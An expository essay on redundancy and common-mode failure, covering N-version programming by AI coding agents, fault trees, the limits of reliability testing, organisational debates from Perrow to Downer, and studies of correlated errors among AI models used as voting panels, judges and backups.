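N-version programming has remained rare because writing three versions costs roughly three times as much as writing one. AI coding agents, which write and test programs from a written description, have made extra versions cheap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with agents in place of students.

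The experiment used the original specification, five agent systems with 23 underlying models between them, and three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust). Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Most of the others produced no usable program or crashed at once, and only four gave wrong answers. On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

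This ratio of 3.7 understates the overlap. One very bad program failed 10,469 times, and it accounts for about 85 of the 115 shared failures expected by chance. Without that program, the expected number falls to about 30, but at least 419 shared failures remain, about 14 times as many. Of the 158 pairs of failing programs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Much of this came from one geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right test uses the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For example, a circle of radius 1 encloses the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), which lie almost in a line, but the circle through them has a radius of about 5. Programs in all three languages made this mistake,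 and so did several agent systems. Unlike the circle error, another shared error came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to compare angles.

Ron and colleagues also simulated majority voting for all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a group failed 131 times, while 11,844 of the groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

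The evidence is weaker than these totals suggest. A group with at least two perfect programs cannot fail, whatever the third does. With 27 perfect programs and 21 others, the number of such groups is

C(27, 3) + C(27, 2) × 21 = 2,925 + 7,371 = 10,296

In 87% of the groups that never failed, at least two of the three programs had no faults. In the other 1,548, at least two programs had faults but never failed on the same input, so the vote was always right even though most of the programs were faulty. The remaining 5,452 groups failed about 416 times on average and never more than 419 times. These counts are so close that voting seems to have removed almost all the individual mistakes and left the shared one.

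The improvement in the average depends heavily on the very bad program, which accounts for 218 of the 387 failures. The other 47 programs average about 173, and the voting figure of 131 is only about a quarter lower than that. Protection against a bad program is still useful, because nobody knows in advance which one is bad. But a longer acceptance test would have removed this one at much less cost than running three programs for as long as the system is in service. It failed on about 1% of inputs, so it had a one-in-eight chance of passing 200 tests and would almost certainly have failed at least one of a thousand.

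*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) is a larger study in which twelve language models wrote programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed basic tests and simulated voting among the rest. Average reliability was 0.88 for a single program, 0.90 with voting among three and 0.91 with voting among five.

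They then compared this gain with the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. Groups of three programs achieved 0.43 of that gain, and groups of five achieved 0.44. When all the programs came from the same model, the share was 0.27 for three and 0.24 for five. Groups that mixed models reached 0.44. Mixing languages helped less, and mixing prompts made little difference, even though one of the prompts asked for unconventional solutions. The best combination of two models had a reliability of 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 that its stronger model achieved alone.

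In 66% of pairs, the two programs failed on the same ordinary inputs significantly more often than chance would predict. The figure was 72% for edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. This could mean that diversity helps less in unusual conditions, but part of the gap may exist because there were about twice as many edge-case tests, which makes the same amount of overlap easier to detect.

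Nogueira and colleagues also read some of the faulty code. For one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had the same underlying fault. The problem required determining how values on a grid were connected, but these programs used only overall quantities such as the grid's size. Programs that fail different tests can therefore still be based on the same misunderstanding of the problem, and may fail together on an input that the tests do not include.

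The study did not include the largest models, and contest problems differ from the software in a rocket or an air traffic system. The calculation of how independent programs would perform also assumes that all tests of one type on a problem are equally difficult. Real tests vary in difficulty, and Eckhardt and Lee's model shows that this alone produces shared failures, so the shortfall does not prove that the models approach problems in the same way. Whatever its cause, the shortfall reduces the benefit of voting. Whether AI models also give the same wrong answers when they check one another's work is a separate question.

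### Not independent, but possibly still useful

Every experiment that has tested whether independently written versions fail independently has rejected that hypothesis, but Les Hatton argued in 1997 that several versions can still be worth having. Even if failures overlap, a majority vote among three versions may be much more reliable than one version, and a developer may find it hard to improve a single program by the same factor. The published averages give this some support.

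| Experiment | One version fails | Majority of three fails | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA, 18 programs, early 1980s | 0.27 | 0.20 | 1.4 times |
| Virginia and Irvine, 27 student programs, 1986 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | about 18 times |
| NASA, 20 programs, late 1980s | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 30 times |
| 48 programs by AI agents, 2026 | 0.00039 | 0.00013 | 3 times |

The first three rows come from Knight and Leveson's reply. In their experiment, independent failures would have reduced the average failure probability for three programs to about 0.000001. The actual figure was nearly 40 times higher, but still about 18 times lower than for a single program. This is a good reason to use three versions to reduce failures, but an engineer who promises the independent figure is badly wrong.

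A weakness of Hatton's argument is that it depends on voting keeping its advantage as the single versions improve. Knight and Leveson suggested that testing may catch individual mistakes more easily than those shared by several versions, which come from misunderstandings that testers can also have. If so, careful testing would leave mainly the faults that voting cannot remove, and the advantage would shrink. The 2026 experiment resembles this, with many perfect programs and one dominant shared mistake. But the four experiments differ too much in their problems and inputs to show a trend, and the improvement from voting clearly does not depend on the failure rate alone.

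It is better to compare writing several versions with what else the same money could buy, which for AI-written code includes a stronger model or a few thousand more tests. Several versions are also useful during development, even if only one goes into service, because a disagreement between them points to an error or an unclear requirement. Comparing their outputs will not reveal an error when all the versions make the same mistake.

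Separately written software might have prevented the UK failure. The specification covered duplicate waypoints, and one programming team left out the logic, so a second team could well have included it. NERL already uses different software in its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but said the cost of developing, integrating and approving it was the main obstacle to wider use. Separate teams would probably have helped less on Ariane 5. One team might have happened to store the value in a larger number format, but they would all have worked from a specification that left out the rocket's trajectory and required the unit to shut down after any error.

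## What analysis and testing can say about failures nobody listed

The specification for Ariane 5's inertial reference unit left out the rocket's trajectory, so every team working from it could have missed the same problem. Engineers can look for such gaps in two main ways before a system enters service. They can list what might go wrong and work out the consequences, or they can run the system for a long time and count its failures. A list can include very rare events, but only if somebody thinks of them. Testing can also reveal failures nobody listed, though it has to last long enough for a rare one to occur.

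### Failure modes and effects analysis

Failure modes and effects analysis starts from the parts of a system. For example, an emergency cooling system might have one tank feeding two lines, each with a pump and a valve, and either line can deliver enough water. For each part, the analyst writes down the ways it could fail, how each failure would affect the system, and how the operators would notice.

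| Part | Failure mode | Effect on the system | How operators notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump A | Does not start | Only line B delivers water | Low flow in line A |
| Valve A | Stuck closed | Only line B delivers water | Monthly test |
| Valve A | Stuck open | None while cooling is needed | Monthly test |
| Tank | Empty | No cooling | Level sensor |

Pump B and valve B have the same rows. Analysts often score each row for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, so that designers can deal with the worst failures first. Here the tank stands out because both lines depend on it.

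An analyst can check a list of parts against the drawings, but has no equivalent reference for the ways each part can fail. Analysts compile that list from experience, test records and imagination. A table that gave zero volts as the only possible output of a failed accelerometer on the Boeing 777 would have looked complete, but it would have missed the output that the failed accelerometer actually produced.

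The table also covers one failure at a time. An airliner has over a million parts, which make about 500 billion pairs, too many to examine, so analysts decide which parts could affect each other. Downer quotes a 1980 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which said that the analysis of an aircraft system left out failures in neighbouring systems or structures. The engine and the hydraulic pipes on flight 232 were such neighbours.

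### Fault trees

To build a fault tree, an analyst puts an unwanted event at the top, such as "no cooling water", and asks what could cause it directly. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient alone, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together. The analyst repeats the question for each cause until reaching events with known probabilities.

For the cooling system, the top event occurs if the tank is empty OR both lines fail. Both lines fail if line A fails AND line B fails. A line fails if its pump OR its valve fails. Suppose that a pump fails with probability 0.01, a valve sticks closed with probability 0.002, and the tank is empty with probability 0.00001. If these events are independent, then

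P(no water) ≈ 0.00001 + (0.01 + 0.002)² ≈ 0.00015

The tree also gives the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the top event. The five here are the empty tank alone and four pairs, each with one failure from each line. A designer can find where redundancy is missing by looking for cut sets with only one member.

If the power cables of both pumps run through one duct, and a fire there has a probability of 0.001 when the system is needed, the true probability of losing all the water is about 0.00115, more than seven times the calculated figure. The tree that omits the fire is still consistent, and its arithmetic is correct. In a tree like this, where an extra failure never helps the system, leaving out a cause can only lower the calculated probability of failure.

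More reviewers may find missing branches. If two analysts work separately and produce nearly the same list, that is encouraging, but both may have missed the same failures because they studied the same accidents and textbooks. Knight and Leveson's programmers also worked separately and still made some of the same mistakes. Hazard analysis by control structure widens the search to unsafe commands as well as broken parts, but it cannot prove that the list is complete either.

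Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why such models are weak against design errors in particular. Analysts often derive the model directly from the design, so it contains the interactions that the designer planned and omits what the specification omits. They suggest treating the model's correctness as uncertain too. A cautious analyst assumes that the system fails whenever the model is wrong, which gives

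P(failure) ≤ P(failure, if the model is right) + P(the model is wrong)

If the analyst is 99% sure that the cooling tree is complete, the bound is about 0.01, almost all of it from the 1% of doubt. The bound is conservative, because a system can survive many events that its designers left out. But to establish a probability of one in a billion this way, analysts would have to be wrong about completeness in fewer than one analysis in a billion.

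### What failure-free hours show

A test avoids the problem of the list because it counts failures from every cause, including causes nobody has thought of. Suppose that a system fails at a constant rate λ per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is

P(no failure in n hours) = e^(−λn)

If nothing fails in a test lasting n hours, the true failure rate λ could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which the test would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures. Setting that chance, e^(−λn), to 0.05 gives λ = 2.996/n, or about 3/n. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the bound is 0.003 per hour, so the test cannot rule out an average of one failure every two weeks.

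Showing that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That is 342,000 years for one machine, or 342 years for a thousand machines running in parallel. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculates how long testers should expect to wait for a single failure in a system that may fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion. The expected wait is 1.14 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

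Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from an observer's beliefs and updates them as evidence arrives. For an observer who begins with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that a system with n failure-free hours behind it will run for another t hours is

P(another t hours without failure) = n/(n + t)

A system that has run without failing has an even chance of running for as long again, if the observer had no prior opinion of it. That observer would need to see a billion hours without failure to give the system an even chance of lasting another billion. An observer who already has a favourable opinion needs less evidence, but most of the confidence then has to come from that opinion. In one example, someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours and can test for only a thousand has to believe the million-hour figure before testing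 begins.

A developer might try to justify such a belief by pointing to earlier successes. If a method has succeeded on all k previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, the same approach puts the chance of success on the next project at (k + 1)/(k + 2). After ten successes, this is 11/12, leaving about an 8% chance of failure. The calculation also assumes that the new project is like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

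Correcting faults as they appear does not shorten testing enough. The largest faults show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and correcting it brings less improvement. In test data from a command and control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Butler and Finelli fitted a growth curve to six experimental programs and extended it to the level of reliability that flight control requires. By that estimate, finding the last necessary fault alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

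Multiplying the measured failure rates of redundant units does not avoid the need for very long tests, because testing cannot establish that the units fail independently at failure rates this low either. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they are independent, two of them fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose the real rate of joint failure is once in 10 million hours, a thousand times higher. A test lasting 100 years would have only about an 8% chance of showing even one joint failure, and the testers would probably conclude that the programs were independent.

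### Systems that are easier to test

These results apply to systems that run continuously, such as flight controls that handle ten inputs a second. A system that acts rarely is much easier to test. In Butler and Finelli's example, if the system handles only one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls from 1.14 million years to about 16 months.

An emergency shutdown system acts only on demand, so testers can count demands instead of hours. After n failure-free demands, the bound on the probability of failure per demand is again 3/n. At the time of the 1993 paper, British nuclear guidance did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Showing a failure probability that low takes about 30,000 failure-free demands, which is practical if the tests are realistic. In *Validation of ultra-high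 dependability…* (2011), a short look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini report that the protection system at the Sizewell B reactor had needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, and that the one for a proposed new British reactor needed 10⁻⁹. Showing these would take 30 million and 3 billion failure-free demands.

By then, cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible. But the simulator has to reproduce the real plant, and another program has to check whether each output is right. If the checking program is based on the same misunderstanding as the software, it will accept the resulting wrong answer every time, so a longer test adds little.

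Engineers disagree about what to conclude from these limits. According to Littlewood and Strigini, some want to abandon probabilities for design faults because people are tempted to deceive themselves with the numbers. Others use the same limits to defend aviation's practice of certifying software by how carefully its developers worked, without a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini reject both positions. They argue that judging whether one set of working practices is safer than another depends on how often systems fail, and that a calculation showing weak grounds for confidence is useful to whoever has to decide. They also say they never proposed one numerical limit for all software. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and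 that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

Littlewood and Strigini show why it is reasonable to require a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

### The chance that the next cause is new

Faults that rarely cause errors can add up to a large risk. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. No tester would expect to find any particular one of these faults, but a program with 1,000 of them would fail about once every five years, almost always for a reason nobody had seen before.

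An operator with a record of incidents can estimate how much of the risk comes from causes that have not yet appeared. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method during their wartime codebreaking, and Good published it in 1953. If a record contains N incidents, and n₁ of their causes appear exactly once, then

P(the next incident has a new cause) ≈ n₁/N

With 200 incidents, 30 of which have a cause that occurs only once, the estimate is 30/200, or 15%.

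This works because of what happens if one incident is picked at random from the record and treated as if it had not happened yet. Of the 200 incidents, 30 have a cause that appears nowhere else in the record, so there is a 15% chance that the picked incident's cause is new to the other 199. The actual next incident is in almost the same position, with 200 earlier incidents instead of 199. The estimate doesn't require knowing how many possible causes exist or how likely each is.

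If the 200 incidents occurred over five years, the operator can expect about six incidents with new causes in the coming year. This estimate helps the operator decide how much to spend on general measures, such as spare time, spare staff and ways to stop safely, and how much to spend on measures against known causes. If only 1% of the recorded incidents had causes that appeared just once, the operator would have a better case for concentrating on known causes.

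The 15% depends on how finely the operator classifies causes. Few causes will be unique if the operator counts all pump leaks as one cause, but many will be if it separates leaks by the type of seal and the shift that fitted it. The estimate also doesn't measure severity. The next new cause may delay a delivery or destroy the plant, and a record of small incidents reveals little about which.

Good maintenance also makes the estimate harder to interpret. If an operator permanently removes each cause after its first appearance, every cause in the record appears only once and the formula gives 100%. That is correct, because any further incident must have a new cause, but it does not mean that the plant is dangerous. How often incidents occur, and whether they are becoming rarer, is then a better guide to the plant's safety.

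### When conditions change

The 3/n bound and the Good–Turing estimate both assume that each cause of failure will stay as probable as it was when the record was collected. If the record comes from testing, the tests must also present inputs about as often as they occur in service. Ariane 5 reused software that had a clean record on Ariane 4, but the new rocket's higher velocity was certain to produce an input that had been impossible on the old one.

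Less obvious changes can have the same effect, such as an airline moving an aircraft to a dustier route, a plant replacing experienced technicians, or equipment ageing beyond the years in the record. A repair can also add a fault. Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody can put an upper limit on the damage from a bad correction, so the count of failure-free hours should strictly restart after every correction. An attacker looking for weaknesses breaks the assumption completely, because they choose inputs that rarely or never occurred before.

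Even in an unchanging environment, a long record without failures can be weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. By the 3/n rule, the 15 million flight plans processed successfully before the UK air traffic failure support an upper bound of one failure in 5 million plans. At the busy-hour rate of 800 plans, 5 million plans arrive in about 260 days. The record was therefore compatible with a failure of this kind every few years.

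When a failure probability is too small to establish from the record alone, analysts also have to use a model, usually one that multiplies the failure probabilities of redundant units. Social scientists have argued for decades about how far to trust redundancy, in organisations as well as machines.

### Landau's defence and Perrow's objection

In a 1969 article on public administration, the political scientist Martin Landau defended redundancy against reformers who regarded duplication and overlap between government offices as waste. He used the engineers' argument for having several independent channels for each task, and pointed out that the US constitution deliberately duplicates functions, for example with two legislative chambers. In his view, measuring efficiency on a normal day misses the purpose of the spare channel.

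Charles Perrow, a sociologist, reached a gloomier conclusion in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve there had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators believed the valve was shut and cut back the emergency cooling. Perrow argued that such accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that neither designers nor operators expect or can quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another so fast that nobody has time to work out what is happening. He called these accidents normal because they follow from the structure of the system, though they may be very rare.

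In Perrow's account, safety devices are no simple cure, because each adds parts and connections. Downer reports that Perrow thought the Space Shuttle's extensive redundancy made it mysterious even to its designers. Perrow wrote that two engines are better than one and four better than two, but he objected to the belief that adding more spare units can make any system safe enough. He also thought that better management could not solve the problem, because unexpected interactions require people on the spot to improvise, while tight coupling requires them to follow central instructions without delay, and an organisation cannot do both. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

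### High-reliability organisations

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to manage what Perrow thought impossible. They observed US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, and called them high-reliability organisations. Flight operations on a carrier are complex and tightly coupled, and the crew is young and changes constantly. Yet serious accidents were much rarer than the researchers would have expected from those conditions.

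They explained this partly by redundancy, in Landau's sense. Several people watch each landing, and even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop it. Downer reports that Rochlin and colleagues criticised "mechanistic management models" that remove such overlap for efficiency. The researchers also answered Perrow's argument about central control. On a carrier, orders follow rank in routine work, but constant training lets the crew quickly hand authority to whoever knows most about the problem in an emergency, then return to the usual chain of command.

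Such organisations can also weaken a coupling after discovering it. Downer describes a Lockheed L-1011 on which several engines failed because the same maintenance staff had refitted the oil lines on all three without sealing rings. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft across wide oceans must now have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine. The rule protects against a class of maintenance errors, including ones nobody has made yet.

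This research is limited because the team chose organisations with good records and then looked for what they had in common. An organisation with the same habits that later had a disaster would probably not have been in the sample. The navy also pays for large crews and constant practice, which a private company may not do.

### Sagan on guards and overconfidence

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US authorities hurried to add security guards at nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, used this case to argue that adding people can make a system less secure. His three reasons all concern how the units affect one another.

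Adding guards can increase common-mode errors because any guard might secretly help an attacker. If one guard in 5,000 would do so, a force of 50 has about a 1% chance of including one, and a force of 100 has about a 2% chance. If a single insider can defeat the whole force, doubling the number of guards roughly doubles the risk that an insider defeats it.

In social shirking, people work less carefully because they expect somebody else to catch what they miss. Suppose one inspector working alone misses 10% of problems. Two equally careful and independent inspectors together would miss only 1%. But if each relaxes and misses 32%, together they miss 0.32², or about 10%, which is no better than one inspector working alone. If each misses more than 32%, the two together do worse than the one.

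Overcompensation means taking greater risks because a backup exists. Downer's example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. NASA knew that the rubber O-rings sealing its booster rockets were troublesome, but each had a second ring behind it and no flight had breached both. That record helped persuade managers that they could keep flying. In January 1986 a joint failed during launch, and all seven astronauts died.

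Sagan acknowledged that these mechanisms do not prove that more guards would fail to improve security, only that planners need to consider the side effects. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) used a computer simulation to test the effect of adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Such a simulation can show that an idea is coherent and under which assumptions it holds, but it is not evidence of how real guards behave.

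### Downer on calculated and observed reliability

Downer accepts that redundancy makes aircraft safer, but doubts that anyone can know how much safer by multiplying the units' failure probabilities. The result depends on judgements about whether the units are separate and different enough, and no instrument can measure either quality. When Boeing sought approval for the 747-400, American and European regulators applied an identically worded rule about keeping redundant wiring apart. The Europeans read it more strictly and made Boeing redesign the wiring late in the process, so two versions of the aircraft exist.

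Using different designs for the same job raises a similar problem, because someone has to decide which differences matter. Engineers can specify wires of different thickness, or build one unit without wires, but both units may still need electricity. Two very different engines built for birds of up to four pounds will both have trouble with a 20-pound swan, because their designers made the same assumption about how heavy a bird would be.

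A redundant system also needs a mechanism to select which unit to use, and that mechanism is itself critical. If engineers duplicate it, they need another mechanism to choose between the duplicates, so at some point a single element has to work. Downer notes that manufacturers can avoid proving that element's reliability by giving the decision to a pilot. Regulators assess crews separately from aircraft, so this removes the uncertainty from the aircraft's reliability calculation without making the aircraft safer.

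Yet airliners are about as reliable as their manufacturers calculate. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, argues that this is because the predictions really rest on experience with earlier aircraft rather than on tests and models. Regulators know how those aircraft performed over enormous numbers of flights, and new ones differ from them only a little. Manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before putting them into airliners. Investigators study each accident closely, and the lessons remain useful because the next design is so similar. After two de Havilland Comets broke up in 1954, for example, manufacturers learned to avoid the sharp window corners where cracks formed, a danger that earlier pressure tests had not revealed.

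Downer contrasts conventional airliners with Concorde, a supersonic airliner with a new wing shape, new alloys and a much higher cruising altitude. Concorde had one fatal crash in 27 years of service, but the whole fleet made only about 50,000 flights. For conventional airliners, he cites an estimate that a passenger taking one random flight a day would need about 19,000 years to reach an even chance of dying in a crash, a risk of roughly one in 10 million per flight. Because a single crash is so little evidence, Concorde's true accident rate could plausibly have been anywhere from one in 9,000 to one in 2 million flights. Even the lowest rate in that range is worse than the conventional airliners' record.

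### What the evidence can decide

The participants agree more than the titles of their works suggest. None of them objects to an airliner's spare engine, and Landau's argument already required the channels to be independent. Sagan asks whether adding a unit helps in a given place, and investigators can answer that case by case by measuring how people change their behaviour. Downer doubts that a calculation can replace experience, and the arithmetic of testing supports him for failure rates near one in a billion hours.

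The deepest disagreement, between Perrow and the Berkeley researchers, is over whether good organisation can keep accidents acceptably rare in complex, tightly coupled systems. Their evidence often cannot settle it. By the 3/n rule, ten years without a major accident shows only that an organisation's accident rate is probably below three in ten years. Perrow can say that the accident has not happened yet, and if one does happen, a defender of the Berkeley view can say that the organisation was no longer highly reliable. To decide between the two views, researchers would have to classify many organisations in advance and then compare their accidents over a long time.

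Commercial aviation comes closest to such a test because it has so many flights. Its record shows that complex, fast-moving systems can have very low accident rates, which counts against a strong reading of Perrow, though he thought aviation had unusual incentives to be safe. The record does not show that other industries can do the same. The Boeing 737 MAX also shows how fragile the method is. It was a modest revision of a 1960s design, but a new function that could push the nose down relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

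Nuclear power has much less experience to draw on. According to Downer, about 400 commercial reactors were operating in early 2011, in many different designs. If all 400 had run since the mid-1950s without an accident, they would have accumulated roughly 22,000 reactor-years, enough to support a claim of at most about one accident per 7,000 reactor-years. He cites estimates of the actual rate ranging from one serious meltdown per 1,300 reactor-years to one per 3,600, far higher than official assessments had predicted. The industry replies that the reactors that failed differ from those now in use. If so, the failed reactors' years of safe operation are also poor evidence about current reactors.

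## AI models that check or back up one another

Shared weaknesses are easier to measure in AI models than in reactors, which are too few and too varied for precise measurement. A researcher can ask dozens of models the same thousands of questions and see which mistakes coincide. Most of this research concerns large language models, which learn from huge collections of text and answer questions in ordinary language.

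Developers make AI models check or back up one another in three main ways. In a panel, several models answer the same question and the system uses the most common answer. In judging, one model decides whether another's output is right or safe. In failover, a second model takes over when the first fails. These arrangements resemble voting sensors, fault detectors and standby units, respectively, and work best when the models fail on different occasions.

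### Outages and wrong answers

A second model from another company is a good backup when the first is unreachable. If two providers are each unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year, and their outages are independent, both are down at once for only about 13 minutes a year. An outage is also easy to detect, because the request returns an error or no answer.

Two providers' outages are not independent if both rent machines in the same cloud region, or if one fails and its customers all move to the other at once and overload it. A shared connection can have the same effect. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen models and reached them all through one gateway service. That is convenient for an experiment, but a business that did the same would lose access to all fifteen whenever the gateway failed.

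Wrong answers are harder to protect against, partly because they may not trigger a switch to the second model. Manrique and colleagues collected 11,055 free-text answers to questions about Colombian law. AI judges rated how directly each answer addressed the question and how well it matched an expert's answer. The two ratings were almost unrelated (correlation 0.08), so an answer that sounded relevant was hardly more likely to be correct. Even if another check flags an answer, switching helps only if the second model tends to be right where the first is wrong.

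### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford University. Accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions both models got wrong and counted how often the two models chose the same wrong option.

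| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected from random choice among wrong options | 13% | 33% |

In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their departures from human ratings were also correlated.

Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people who took the same tests would also cluster on them. The gap between 60% and the random rate of 33% therefore does not prove that the models have much in common beyond the question. The cause makes no difference to a vote, however, because several models that choose the same wrong option can outvote the models that choose the right one.

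Comparing pairs of models gives better evidence that they share weaknesses. Two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face. After Kim and colleagues controlled for company, agreement on errors was also higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, by about 5 points on Hugging Face and 13 on Helm. A customer who buys two excellent models from different companies may therefore get less diversity than expected. In an extreme case on Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

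Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Their measure builds on a simple correction for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the basic version, two models count as agreeing on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A similarity of zero means that the models agree no more often than independent models of the same accuracy would. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by also accounting for which wrong option each model favours and how strongly.

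Part of the rise in similarity may come from errors in the tests' answer keys. As models improve, a growing share of their remaining "mistakes" will be on questions where the key is wrong and good models agree on the right answer. But the finding does not depend on one dataset or research group, so a designer would be unwise to assume that better models will err more independently.

Kim and colleagues simulated one consequence for job applicants, whose applications to other employers are a kind of backup. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable, and good human recruiters would have rejected them too. But an applicant whom the models misjudge in the same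 way benefits little from applying elsewhere.

### What a vote is worth

Statisticians can express the loss from correlation as an effective number of votes. Suppose that n models are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. Then

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. The average of n independent votes has 1/n the variance of a single vote, but if each pair of votes has correlation ρ, the fraction is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The effective number is the number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance.

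Five models with ρ at 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5 independent votes. Fifteen count as 1.6, and no number of models can exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.7. Reducing ρ to 0.2 would raise the value of the five models to 2.8 votes. As with the beta factor, adding units soon helps very little, and reducing what they share helps more. The formula describes how much the average vote varies. The chance of a wrong majority also depends on how the errors are grouped, so two panels with the same ρ can have different chances of a wrong majority.

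In the Colombian study, published in October 2026, the fifteen models also answered 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The majority vote got 84.3% right, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, because the models fail together.

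That conclusion doesn't account for the panel's weak members. The fifteen models averaged 74.6%, and the two weakest scored below 59%. The vote scored almost ten points above the average but about six points below the best model. This shortfall required both weak members and correlated errors. If models with these accuracies had erred independently, a majority would have been right on about 98% of the questions, which is higher than the best model's score. If all fifteen had been as accurate as the best, the vote would have scored roughly 90% even with correlated errors. The six points therefore can't be meaningfully divided between the two causes. A vote among only the four strongest models, which scored between 86% and 91%, would show how much the others lowered the vote's accuracy.

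Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the group has knowledge that voting fails to recover. The figure is weak evidence for this inference, because if fifteen people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions.

The models' errors on some of the hardest questions had an obvious common cause. These questions referred to a document that the prompt did not include, or to a court ruling issued after the models were trained. A better panel would not have helped, but giving the models the missing text might have.

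### Three observers of one teammate

A vote can fail when most members are wrong, but some systems are safer because they fail only when every member is wrong. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) studied such a case using Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give one another hints. Each player followed one of two hidden conventions for interpreting hints, and language models had to infer the conventions from a transcript of the first two rounds. Three observers judged each teammate. If at least one was right, the team could usually save that teammate's important cards.

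The following results are for three copies of the same model, on teammates who had received a hint and so had given some evidence of their convention.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One observer wrong | 32% | 11% |
| All three wrong, if independent | 3.4% | 0.15% |
| All three wrong, measured | 16% | 9% |

The better model made about a third as many errors, but the redundant team's failure rate fell by less than half. Beaumaster and Schrater calculate how many independent observers would fail together as rarely as the team, by dividing the logarithm of the joint failure probability by the logarithm of a single observer's failure probability. This measure differs from the effective number of votes but gives similarly discouraging results. Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini were equivalent to 1.64 independent observers, and three copies of Opus 5.5 to 1.11. The errors the better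 model avoided were mainly ones on which its copies would have disagreed. Giving Opus 5.5 the maximum time to reason used 13 times as much text per answer but did not change its accuracy on these teammates.

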